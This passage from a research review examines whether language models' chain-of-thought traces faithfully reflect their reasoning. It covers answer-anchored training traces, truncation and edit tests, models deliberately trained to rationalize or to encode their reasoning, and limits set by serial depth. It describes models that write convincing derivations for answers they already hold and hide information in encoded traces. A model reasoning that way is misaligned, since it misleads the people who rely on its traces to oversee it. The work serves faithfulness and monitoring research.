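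On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% after STaR without rationalization and 72.5% with it. On GSM8K, rationalization made little difference (10.1% without it and 10.7% with it) and supplied only 0.5% of the training questions. The effect was much larger on addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with rationalization. In a later experiment with more digits, the model also solved many sums of nine and ten digits, lengths it had never seen in training.

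So training on traces written from the answer doesn't always prevent out-of-distribution generalization. Addition may be an unusually safe case, because the traces had a fixed layout with one line for each pair of digits and its carry, so the correct trace is the same whether or not the writer knows the sum. A commonsense question allows many more possible explanations, and the model can follow the hint even when its own reasoning points elsewhere. In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues left hints in part of the training data so that the model would not lose the ability to use them. One question asked where a man might have been waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model argued that people wait for flights at an airport, and then gave the hinted answer, a train station. A reader can see the problem in this trace because the argument doesn't support the answer, but a more capable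 model might have hidden it by writing a good argument for the train station.

### What changes when the answer disappears

Let Q be the question, A the answer and R the reasoning trace. The *teacher*, the model that writes the training data, samples traces from P(R | Q, A), the distribution of traces given both the question and the answer. The *student* trained on these traces has to sample its own from P(R | Q), because it doesn't have the answer at test time.

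In principle the two distributions are closely related. By Bayes' rule,

P(R | Q, A) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q).

Suppose a model working on the bakery problem writes a valid trace 8% of the time, an invalid trace that still ends in 6 another 2% of the time, and gets the answer wrong the remaining 90%. Conditioning on the answer 6 leaves 80% valid traces and 20% invalid ones. STaR without rationalization produces the same mixture by discarding every output with a wrong answer. The model can produce all the surviving traces from the question alone.

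A model with the answer in its prompt need not follow this rule. Given the 6, it may write the trace that adds trays to bags, which it would almost never write if it had to find the answer itself. A student trained on that trace learns to imitate a step that made sense only because the writer already knew the answer. Peng and colleagues argue that students pick up a linear, confident style with little exploration, and that this style fails when the answer is unknown. They expect the most damage on unfamiliar problems, where similarity to the training examples can't make up for the missing answer.

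### Three measures of anchoring

Peng and colleagues use three measures to estimate how strongly a trace depends on the answer. In their data, an answer is a full response to a user's request, so it contains many words.

*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's own vocabulary that appears in the trace:

lexical = Σ idf(w) · min(n_R(w), n_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) · n_A(w).

Both sums run over the content words w of the answer that are not in the question. The counts n_R(w) and n_A(w) are the number of times w occurs in the trace and in the answer, and the weight idf(w) is larger for rarer words. Suppose the question is why bread dough rises and the answer is "Yeast turns sugar into gas", with weights of 5 for yeast, 3 for sugar, 3 for gas and 1 for turns. A trace that mentions only yeast and sugar, once each, scores (5 + 3)/12, or 0.67. A trace that calls yeast "the living ingredient" and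 uses none of the four words scores 0, even if the writer could see the answer while writing it.

*Trajectory anchoring* looks at how the answer affects each choice of the next token. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain the model is about that token:

trajectory = (1/T) × Σ [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)],

where T is the number of tokens in the trace. If four next tokens are equally likely without the answer, the entropy is 2 bits. If the answer narrows them to two, it is 1 bit, a drop of 1. If the following token is equally certain either way, the drop there is 0, and the average over the two positions is 0.5. Computing this at every token is expensive, so the experiments sample five positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through each trace.

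*Probabilistic anchoring* runs in the other direction and asks how much the trace helps to predict the answer. With ℓ for the average base-2 log-probability of the answer's tokens,

probabilistic = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)],

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the answer to the bakery problem is the single token 6. If its probability is 1/16 from the question alone and 1/2 after the trace, ℓ rises from −4 to −1 and the score is 3/4.

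A good derivation also scores above zero, because it is supposed to lead to the answer. The valid bakery trace would score close to 1, since the answer is easy to predict after "24 ÷ 4". A trace that leaks the answer can get the same score. The measure is therefore useful mainly for comparing traces written for the same questions and answers, and even then a lower score may only mean that a trace is vague. Peng and colleagues had a model judge whether each trace still aimed at the same request, stance and kind of output as the reference answer. Nearly all did under every method they compared, which rules out traces that drift off topic but not traces that contain less information.

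### Hiding the answer and planning around it

Peng and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, write traces for requests from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. In the neutral prompt, they asked the model to explain the given answer. In a suppression prompt, they also prohibited any hint of the solution in the explanation and repeated the prohibition three times. In a stronger version, they added that any leak would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler".

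The scores below are rescaled so that 0 is the average for traces written without the answer and 50 is the median of the four methods. They are capped at 100.

| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger suppression | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Suppression slightly reduced the overlap in words but increased trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. A developer who checked only for answer words would have concluded that the instruction worked. Peng and colleagues compare this with the psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking for it. They hypothesize that a model told to avoid the answer may likewise have to keep track of it, but they leave looking for such tracking inside the model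 to later work.

The evidence that suppression fails to reduce anchoring is good, but the evidence that it increases anchoring is weaker and comes mostly from one small model. With Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, and to 50.4 with the stronger prompt. An earlier entropy measure also seemed to show that suppression backfires, but the result did not hold up after recalibration, and the measure turned out to track trace length. Peng and colleagues replaced it and published the failed version in an appendix.

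Their alternative is Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning. The model first writes a skeleton, a numbered list of steps with tags such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate", which describes each operation without its result. For the bakery problem, a line could be "find how many rolls remain after the sale" but not "get 24". The model then writes the full trace from the skeleton. The answer stays in the prompt at both stages, but the model has a plan to follow rather than a prohibition.

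All three scores fell, including on Qwen3-8B. The trajectory score of 33.3 indicates that the traces still depended on the answer. When the researchers changed the answer but kept the question, the content words changed almost as much in the skeleton traces as in the neutral traces (0.86 against 0.90 on their measure of change).

### Results on science and competition mathematics

To see what students learn from such traces, Peng and colleagues collected 100,000 LMArena requests, with reference answers from the large model Qwen3-Max. A teacher model with 235 billion parameters wrote the reverse traces. In a variant called the *distilled skeleton* method, they first fine-tuned the teacher to write skeletons and traces reliably.

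They tested the students on two benchmarks far from the training data. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and the 2025 AIME has 30 problems.

| Training traces | Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.1% | 70.0% | 64.1% | 73.3% |
| Neutral | 49.5% | 33.3% | 60.6% | 56.7% |
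| Suppression | 51.0% | 35.0% | 60.1% | 52.5% |
| Stronger suppression | 51.2% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 49.2% |
| Skeleton | 53.2% | 40.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| Distilled skeleton | 56.6% | 44.2% | 65.2% | 59.2% |

Neutral training cut Qwen3-8B's AIME score from 70.0% to 33.3%. The distilled skeleton method brought it to 44.2%, recovering about 30% of the loss. The larger model lost less. After training with the distilled method, it scored slightly higher than it originally had on GPQA-Diamond but 14 points lower on AIME.

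### How much of the fall is due to anchoring

Peng and colleagues regard the collapse in AIME scores as striking evidence that anchored traces teach harmful habits. They also say that the training data had no mathematics comparable to competition problems, and this alone could explain much of the fall. Qwen3-8B was already a reasoning model, and training it for four passes over 100,000 chat requests could have overwritten some of its mathematical skill regardless of what the traces contained.

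Trace length could also have affected the results. The neutral and skeleton traces in the anchoring analysis averaged fewer than 400 tokens, while a reasoning model may write many thousands on an AIME problem. If the training traces were similarly short, a student model could have learned to stop too early, which would lower its mathematics scores even if the answer had no influence on the traces.

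A control experiment could separate these explanations by training another copy of the model on forward traces, written without the answer, for the same requests and testing it on AIME. Peng and colleagues did not run this control. Every trained model in their AIME comparison learned from reverse traces, so the drop from 70.0% to 33.3% measures the whole effect of the extra training.

Comparing the reverse methods with each other is a fairer test, because the requests and answers are the same. Qwen3-8B scored 6.7 points higher on AIME with skeleton traces than with neutral ones, a difference of two problems out of 30. Qwen3-32B scored the same with both. On GPQA-Diamond, the two models scored 3.7 and 2.1 points higher with skeleton traces. These results slightly favour the skeleton method. Trajectory anchoring predicts the scores poorly. Suppression had raised anchoring, yet Qwen3-8B did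 at least as well after suppression as after neutral training on both benchmarks. Only the AIME scores of Qwen3-32B clearly fit the prediction.

The distilled version has larger gains but also changes more than the anchoring. Its teacher had additional training, on skeletons built from reasoning that Qwen3-Max wrote. The training objective is also puzzling. With S for the skeleton, the paper gives the student's loss as

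−log P(S | Q, A) − log P(R | Q, A, S).

Read literally, the notation puts the answer in the student's input during training but not at test time, which is the mismatch the method was meant to reduce. Either the notation is imprecise or the student improved despite the mismatch.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides better support for the general mechanism. In self-distillation, a model learns from traces that it wrote itself under more favourable conditions. Kim and colleagues varied how much information the teacher had in its context and how many kinds of task the training covered. A teacher with rich information expressed less uncertainty in its reasoning. Its students improved quickly on the tasks they trained on but did worse out of distribution, where expressing doubt and changing course would have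 helped. Performance fell by up to 40% across models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

This fits the claim that a writer who knows too much leaves out the searching that a student needs to learn. It also suggests that narrow training data and an over-informed teacher harm performance in combination. If so, the drop in AIME performance may not divide neatly between missing mathematics and anchoring.

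### A comparison with forward traces

Peng and colleagues compared reverse traces with forward ones on ArenaHard, a benchmark of demanding user requests where a language model judges the responses. They used 16,000 training requests. The teacher produced each forward trace either in a single attempt or by choosing the best of its three attempts. They ran the comparison once with Qwen3-Max-Preview as teacher and judge, and once with Kimi 2.5, a model from a different family.

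| Training traces | ArenaHard score, Qwen3-Max-Preview | ArenaHard score, Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, one attempt | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Forward, best of three | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Neutral reverse | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Skeleton | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Distilled skeleton | 55.1 | 44.0 |

Neutral reverse traces did worse than single forward attempts, but only by 1.2 and 2.4 points. Writing traces from the answer therefore seems to lower performance slightly on requests similar to the training data.

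The table also suggests that reduced anchoring doesn't fully explain the skeleton method's success. A teacher that never had the answer can't have anchored its trace to it, yet students trained on forward traces scored 9.9 points below students trained with the distilled skeleton method with Qwen3-Max-Preview. Something else must have helped, perhaps the explicit plan or the teacher's additional training. These results don't show how forward traces would have done on AIME.

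### Worse reasoning and better-looking reasoning

Training on anchored traces can do two kinds of harm. It can make the student worse at unfamiliar problems, which an accuracy score will show. It can also teach the student to write text that resembles a derivation but isn't one. Accuracy may then stay the same while readers of the traces overestimate the model's reasoning. The AIME results measure only the first kind of harm, because the scoring ignored the traces.

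In a study relevant to the second, two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each rated 500 examples in two passes, on a scale out of 5. In the first pass, each judge saw only the question and the trace and rated how well the trace stood on its own as a derivation. In the second pass, it also saw the answer and rated how far the answer seemed to drive the trace.

| Method | Stands on its own (Claude Opus 4.6) | Stands on its own (GPT-5.4) | Driven by the answer (Claude Opus 4.6) | Driven by the answer (GPT-5.4) |
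|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.38 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 4.48 |
| Suppression | 4.44 | 3.69 | 3.59 | 4.38 |
| Skeleton | 4.62 | 4.11 | 3.45 | 4.16 |
| Distilled skeleton | 4.74 | 4.41 | 2.70 | 3.04 |

Peng and colleagues take this as independent support for their measures, since both judges rank the distilled skeleton method best on both questions. The scores for neutral traces matter more to someone who reads traces as evidence, because Claude Opus 4.6 gave these traces 4.38 out of 5 as standalone derivations even though the teacher had written every one from the answer. Some contain signs of this, such as the heading "Identify Key Themes from the Provided Response" in one neutral trace, but a reader can't rely on finding them.

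The judges did not rate any forward traces, so nobody knows what score an ordinary derivation would have received. They also rated only the training traces, not the ones that students later wrote. The ratings therefore do not measure how much of the polished appearance a student inherits on unfamiliar problems.

### Students trained on false steps

If students learn a method from the traces, training on incorrect traces should hurt their performance. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested this on questions about short texts. In one example, a list gives the dates of a man's jobs, and the question asks where else he worked while he was at a certain university. A correct trace names the relation between the two periods ("during") and quotes the relevant fact. An incorrect trace names the wrong relation and quotes an irrelevant fact, but is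 still paired with the right answer. Rules generated both kinds of trace, so a program could check the students' traces.

The three question sets were CoTemp QA (overlapping dates), MARCO (real search queries), and bAbI (simple deductions). The table gives the students' accuracy.

| Questions and student | Trained without traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
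| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Students trained on correct traces were more accurate than those trained on incorrect traces in four of the seven comparisons and less accurate in three. This supports Bhambri and colleagues' conclusion that correct traces do not reliably produce more accurate students. But in six of the seven rows, students trained without traces did about as well as or better than both other groups. Most of these questions don't require written reasoning, so the content of the traces had little chance to affect accuracy, as with the short iGSM problems. All the test questions came from the same collections as the training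 questions, so the results don't contradict the out-of-distribution losses that Kim and colleagues report.

The students' traces were often wrong even when their answers were right. On bAbI, Bhambri and colleagues report correct answers with incorrect traces on 71.5% of the problems, and correct answers with correct traces on only 22.6%. Their checker is strict, since a trace with the right fact fails if it names the wrong relation. They also argue from a statistical test that trace correctness and answer correctness are independent. However, the test found no significant link, which doesn't show that none exists, and it covered only students trained on incorrect traces.

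One part of the study comes close to the control missing from the AIME experiments. Bhambri and colleagues collected forward traces from DeepSeek-R1 on CoTemp QA, keeping only those with correct answers. They then gave GPT-4o-mini each question with R1's trace and answer and had it write an explanation. For three of the four student models, training on the original R1 traces gave higher accuracy than training on any other kind of trace they compared, including these explanations.

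A hundred people, 25 for each kind of trace, rated how well the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. R1's traces scored 3.31 out of 5, the explanations 4.29 and the short rule-generated traces 4.86. The explanations were therefore easier to follow than R1's traces but worse training material for most of the student models. The difference in training results can't be attributed to knowledge of the answer alone, because a different model wrote the explanations and had R1's reasoning to work from.

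## Editing, removing and transplanting the reasoning

Retraining a small model on swapped or shuffled traces shows what the model gained from them, but outsiders can't retrain a finished commercial model this way. With less compute, they can test any model whose trace they can overwrite by changing the trace, asking for the answer again, and checking whether it changes. This measures trace dependence. It requires neither an answer key nor a program to check the steps, so it works on ordinary questions in ordinary prose.

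### Four edits and a baseline

Most of the tests in use go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the valid bakery trace, 5 trays make 60 rolls, 24 remain after the sale, and 24 ÷ 4 = 6 bags. A researcher can do five things with this trace.

- Cut it off after "60 rolls" and ask for the answer at once. If the model already answers 6, it didn't need the later steps.
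- Insert a mistake, such as 20 rolls left instead of 24, and let the model continue from there. If it ends with 5 bags, it followed the altered text.
- Reword the opening steps and let the model continue. If it now does worse, the exact wording carried something that the meaning did not, such as a hidden code.
- Replace the whole trace with dots. If accuracy stays as high as with the real trace, the model may have needed only the extra computation that goes with extra tokens.
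- Remove the trace altogether, which gives the answer-only baseline.

Lanham and colleagues don't give the question to the model that rewords the trace, because it might solve the problem and include the answer in its rewording. It rewords only the beginning of the trace, because the end usually states the answer and any faithful rewording would preserve it. They read the final answer directly from the probability of each answer letter, so a model without a trace cannot reason in its reply.

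*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) changes the filler test by replacing the entire trace with a single "...", because earlier work had found non-repeating filler more reliable. It scores the trace as faithful if the answer changes. But a single "..." removes the extra computation along with the content, so this version is close to an answer-only baseline and can't test whether extra tokens help by themselves, which was the purpose of the original test.

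### Results on eight sets of questions

Lanham and colleagues tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They sampled 100 traces per question, with an average length of four sentences. They cut each trace short at different points, recorded how often the model gave the same answer as with the full trace, and summarized the result as the *area over the curve*. Suppose the model gives the same answer 40% of the time with none of a trace's four sentences, 60% with one, 80% with two, and 100% with three or four. If these rates are plotted against the fraction of the trace kept and joined with straight lines, the area above the curve is 0.225. A score of 0 means that the trace never affected the answer.

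| Questions | Truncation score | Inserted-mistake score | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
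| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The full trace changed the answer on more than 60% of the algebra questions but on fewer than 10% of the questions in the last three rows. Replacing the trace with dots never raised accuracy, and rewording it hardly changed accuracy. So for this model, neither the extra computation nor information encoded in the exact wording explained the benefit of traces.

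On LogiQA, traces raised accuracy by only one point over the answer-only baseline, but the truncation score is the second highest in the table. The traces must have changed many answers, from right to wrong almost as often as from wrong to right. Comparing accuracy with and without traces shows whether they improved the score, but detecting changes that cancel out requires comparing the answers question by question.

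Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, models changed their answers less often when they were larger or the sums were easier. The researchers concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

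### Why accurate models seem to ignore their reasoning

Much of this pattern has a simpler explanation. A model that can answer a question without a trace will usually give the same answer with one, whether or not it uses the trace.

Suppose two models always give the answer their trace reaches, and their traces are right 95% of the time. Without a trace, the strong model is right on 90% of the questions and the weak one on 40%. If success with a trace is independent of success without one, the strong model is right both ways on 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the questions, and the weak model on 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%. If neither model gives the same wrong answer with and without the trace, removing the trace changes the strong model's answer 14.5% of the time and the weak model's 62%. By this measure, the strong model's reasoning seems to have little effect on its answers, even though both models take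 every answer from the trace.

The table above fits this account. The truncation scores decline almost steadily as accuracy without a trace rises, from 0.44 to 0.26, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.02. Lanham and colleagues themselves suggested that the model may rely more on its trace when it can't do the task without one.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of sizes with three families of open models. They found similar trends but also a second problem. Some small models favour a particular answer letter whatever the question, and this preference leads them to give the same answer with and without a trace. To correct for this, they divided the same-answer rate by the rate at which the model picks the same letter when the options are shuffled. After the correction, the measure of unfaithfulness rose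 with accuracy, and a straight-line relationship accounted for 74% of the variation (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% before. They advise against measuring faithfulness by how often answers change.

The advice is sound, but the figure of 0.74 should be read with caution, because the correction itself creates some of the link with accuracy. It divides a model's same-answer rate by how often its letter stays the same after shuffling. A model that always picks A has a same-answer rate of 100% and never changes its letter, so its corrected score is 1.0. A model that knows the answers might give the same one 90% of the time. With four options, a random shuffle leaves that answer under the same letter a quarter of the time, so the model's corrected score is 0.90 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6. The divisor is therefore smaller for models that read the options and know the answer than for those that guess by letter.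 The argument with the strong and weak models is the better reason to distrust the measure, because it doesn't depend on this correction.

The accuracy problem affects tests with inserted mistakes less, because a model that takes its answers from the trace should follow a wrong step even on an easy question. Lanham and colleagues got almost the same ranking of tasks from this test, with a score of only 0.07 on ARC Easy, so the model probably disregarded much of its reasoning on easy questions. But the model could keep writing after the mistake and correct it, and the test doesn't distinguish a model that does this from one that never used the wrong step.

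Bentham and colleagues raise the possibility that a capable model has absorbed the steps of a familiar argument into its parameters and uses the same information whether or not it writes the steps out. The trace would then be unnecessary for reaching the answer but still a fair description of how the model got there. If an answer depends little on the trace, there is one less reason to believe the trace, but this doesn't prove it false.

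### Testing one step at a time

A score for the whole trace can hide large differences between its steps. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues corrupt individual steps and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer drops. They standardize the drops to make models comparable and call the result Normalized Logit Difference Decay. They found that steps beyond 70–85% of the trace had little effect on the answer, or even a negative one, in three model families on syntactic, logical and arithmetic tasks.

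Once the bakery trace has reached "24 ÷ 4 = 6", a closing sentence that repeats the answer adds nothing. Good human solutions often end the same way, so an idle ending need not be alarming. But it matters to anyone who treats the length of a trace as a sign of effort, or a final "let me check this" as evidence of a check.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, report idle text on a larger scale. At every step of a trace, they checked whether a readout of the model's internal activity already favoured the right answer and whether the text had stated it yet. Suppose the readout starts to favour the right answer at step 2 of a four-step trace and the text states it at step 4. The two agree only at steps 1 and 4, so the agreement is 50%. Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, agreement averaged 61.9%. It ranged from 91.6% for one model on a benchmark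 of knowledge-heavy questions to 4.4% for another on a planning benchmark.

They then sorted 168,302 instances of disagreement into overlapping types. The largest type, at 58.0%, is what they call confabulated steps, in which the readout has settled but the text still contains deliberation. They cite the fact that the readout changed by less than 0.001 at 90.1% of these steps, but this is weak evidence because a step counts as confabulated only if the readout barely changes. An editing test gives much better evidence. When they replaced the text of these steps with other text, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

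The 61.9% figure is harder to interpret. Agreement can be low because the model settles on an answer before writing it, or because the text states the answer while the readout is still below the threshold. The readout also tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model settles early on a wrong one. Li and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lower where traces improved accuracy more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if low agreement simply meant that the reasoning was unneeded. The editing result is more reliable, and it shows that a model can need its trace as a whole and still write many sentences it doesn't need.

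### Models trained to rationalize

Nobody knows the right score for an ordinary model on any of these tests. Lanham and colleagues name this as a key limitation of their work. One way around this is to build models with a known fault and check whether the test finds it.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, did this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. They picked three puzzle tasks on which a different small model scored only 15% to 18% without a trace and 92.5% to 100% with one. This largely avoids the accuracy problem, since a model can't often get the answer without writing something. From 5,000 examples per task they trained four kinds of model:

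- a control, trained on ordinary correct traces;
- a rationalizing model, trained on the same traces but with the correct answer given in the question;
- an encoding model, whose traces replace numbers and key words according to a fixed codebook;
- a model trained to write reasoning about an unrelated task before the right answer, as in the experiments with swapped traces.

Each of their three measures compares p, the probability of the answer after the original trace, with p′, its probability after an edit. For *necessity*, the edit is an instruction not to reason, and

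necessity = (log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′).

Necessity is about 0.91 if the trace raises the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.9, and 0 if the trace makes no difference. *Substantivity* uses the same formula but replaces the trace with an irrelevant one of the same length. *Paraphrasability* replaces the trace with a reworded version and reverses the sign, so a negative score means that rewording lowers the probability of the answer.

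The measures worked broadly as intended. As training went on, necessity distinguished the rationalizing model from the control, paraphrasability identified the encoding model, and substantivity identified the model with irrelevant traces. But the signals appeared and faded at different rates. On one task, the paraphrasability signal was strongest early in training and weaker later.

The rationalizing model is easy to detect because Liu and colleagues left the correct answer in the prompt when they removed the model's trace to compute necessity. The model could copy the answer, so p′ was bound to be high and necessity low. This shows that the measure responds properly when an answer is available from outside, as with a leaked answer key, but not that it can detect a model that settles on an answer by itself and then argues for it. Such a model would be hard to build from these tasks because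 models can rarely solve them without a trace.

The formula is also misleading when the model is nearly certain of the answer with or without the trace. If a trace raises the probability of the answer from 0.99 to 0.999, necessity is about 0.82, almost as high as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone applying the measure to easy questions could conclude that a trace was essential when the model would have given the same answer 99 times out of 100 without it. The raw probabilities should appear next to the score.

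Liu and colleagues also warn that an edit can lower a score simply because the result is unlike anything in the model's training. A model trained to reason at length in a particular format may do badly with an empty or irrelevant trace if its training included none. An answer-only baseline from a finished reasoning model can therefore underestimate how well the model could do without a trace. Training a separate copy to answer directly, as Yu and colleagues did for their puzzles, avoids this problem but requires additional training.

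### Giving the trace to another model

Editing a trace tests whether a model uses its own text. Giving the trace to another model and checking whether it reaches the same answer tests whether the text means the same to other readers. If the trace contains a real argument, it should lead any competent reader to the same answer.

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) transplanted reasoning traces among five open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of their benchmarks was a sample of 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, which ask for a clinical value based on a patient's notes. They gave one model's trace to another in place of its own, then let the second model answer. Sharing traces raised the rate at which two models agreed from a baseline of 25% to 66%.

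Stating the answer in the trace is a trivial way to pass this test. A trace that ends "so the answer is 6" will lead almost any model to answer 6, even if the rest is nonsense. Pal and colleagues therefore had another language model, o4-mini, delete every sentence that stated the final result and keep the rest word for word. The table compares accuracy with and without these sentences for Nemotron, the smallest of the five models, and for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

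| Trace the model received | Accuracy of Nemotron (1.5B) | Accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 45% |
| Nemotron's, complete | 13% | 21% |
| Nemotron's, answer removed | 14% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-20B's, complete | 39% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-20B's, answer removed | 26% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B's, complete | 41% | 40% |
| QwQ-32B's, answer removed | 34% | 39% |

Differences of a few points mean little with 100 problems, but Nemotron gained 29 points from a complete GPT-OSS-20B trace and only 16 from the same trace without the answer. Nearly half of its gain therefore came from sentences it could copy. With traces from QwQ-32B, a larger model, most of the gain remained when the answer was removed.

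The last column shows a real example of the problem with strong models. GPT-OSS-20B scored 45% with no trace and 43% with its own, so the answer-only baseline suggests that its reasoning has little effect. But its score fell to 24% with a poor trace from Nemotron, even without the stated answer, so the model evidently follows a trace even when it doesn't need one.

Agreement is not evidence of validity, because part of the increase in agreement came from models reaching the same wrong answer. When Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on these problems with reinforcement learning, agreement among models that received its traces rose from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy stayed flat at about 30%. For a small Llama model, both rose. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make a trace more persuasive to other models without making it more reliable. The five models that received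 the traces were also not very independent, since at least three were built on Qwen models and may share the same mistakes.

Deleting the answer only partly solves the problem. Deleting "6 bags" from the bakery trace may leave "24 ÷ 4", which reveals the answer just as surely. Deleting that too removes a step of the derivation. Any good derivation makes its conclusion easy to predict, which was also a problem with using probabilistic anchoring to measure whether a writer had seen the answer.

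*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) describes an older method that avoids deletion. It applies to explanations in general and measures how much an explanation helps a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's output. An explanation leaks the answer if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. The method computes the benefit separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the unweighted average of the two.

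Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. These raise the simulator's accuracy from 60% to 100%, a gain of 40 points, while the 20 that don't leak raise it from 50% to 55%. The average gain across all 100 is 33 points, most of it from leaks. The adjusted score weights the two groups equally, giving (40 + 5)/2 = 22.5 points, and the 5-point gain from explanations that don't leak can be seen separately. Transplanted reasoning traces could be grouped the same way, and reporting a result for each group would be more informative than one average.

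The method doesn't treat leakage as a defect in itself, which is clearly right for mathematics. A trace even scores better on the sufficiency measure that Yu and colleagues use if a second model can get the answer from it without the question. A complete derivation and a disguised answer both pass, so someone still has to check the steps against the problem to tell them apart.

### Problems too long to solve in one pass

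The evidence so far gives little reason to trust traces on easy questions. The argument for trusting them is better on hard problems because of how transformers, the standard design for language models, work. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token. Later layers can send their results back to earlier ones only by writing a token, which becomes part of the input. A calculation with more dependent steps than the layers can perform must therefore continue through the written text.

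Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network's computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers and look at chains in which each operation needs the result of the one before. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest such chain that never passes through something a person can interpret, such as a written token. Operations that can run in parallel don't lengthen the chain. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but the longest chain is only three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one.

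For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length adds only 20. In a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from each token to the next, the depth would instead grow in proportion to the length of the text.

Such a model therefore has a firm limit on how much step-by-step work it can do without writing. When a problem needs more, the model must write its intermediate results in the trace. This is a good reason to expect a model to depend on its trace in long reasoning, and it fits the iGSM results.

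The argument is harder to apply to a benchmark because it requires a lower bound on the computation a problem needs, as well as the upper bound on the model, and nobody has that lower bound for a typical competition question. A problem that takes a person two pages may have a shorter solution that runs largely in parallel, and a memorized answer needs no derivation at all. If widely believed conjectures in complexity theory hold, shallow circuits can't solve large instances of some problems, including some kinds of planning, but those results don't establish the size at which a particular model must start writing. The bound of 11,662 elementary operations is also far from tight in practice. The small iGSM model without traces scored only 24.7% on problems of fifteen operations, though each of those operations takes many elementary ones. For a given model and task, a low answer-only score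 alongside a high score with traces is more useful evidence that the text was needed.

The argument also depends on the model's design. Some experimental systems feed their internal activity back into the network instead of turning it into words. If that activity is not interpretable, long reasoning no longer has to pass through the text. For this reason, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose that developers track and report the depth of their models. They find that depth has grown slowly in open models in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including the flagship Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That is the company's own statement, but it suggests that the argument still applies to current models.

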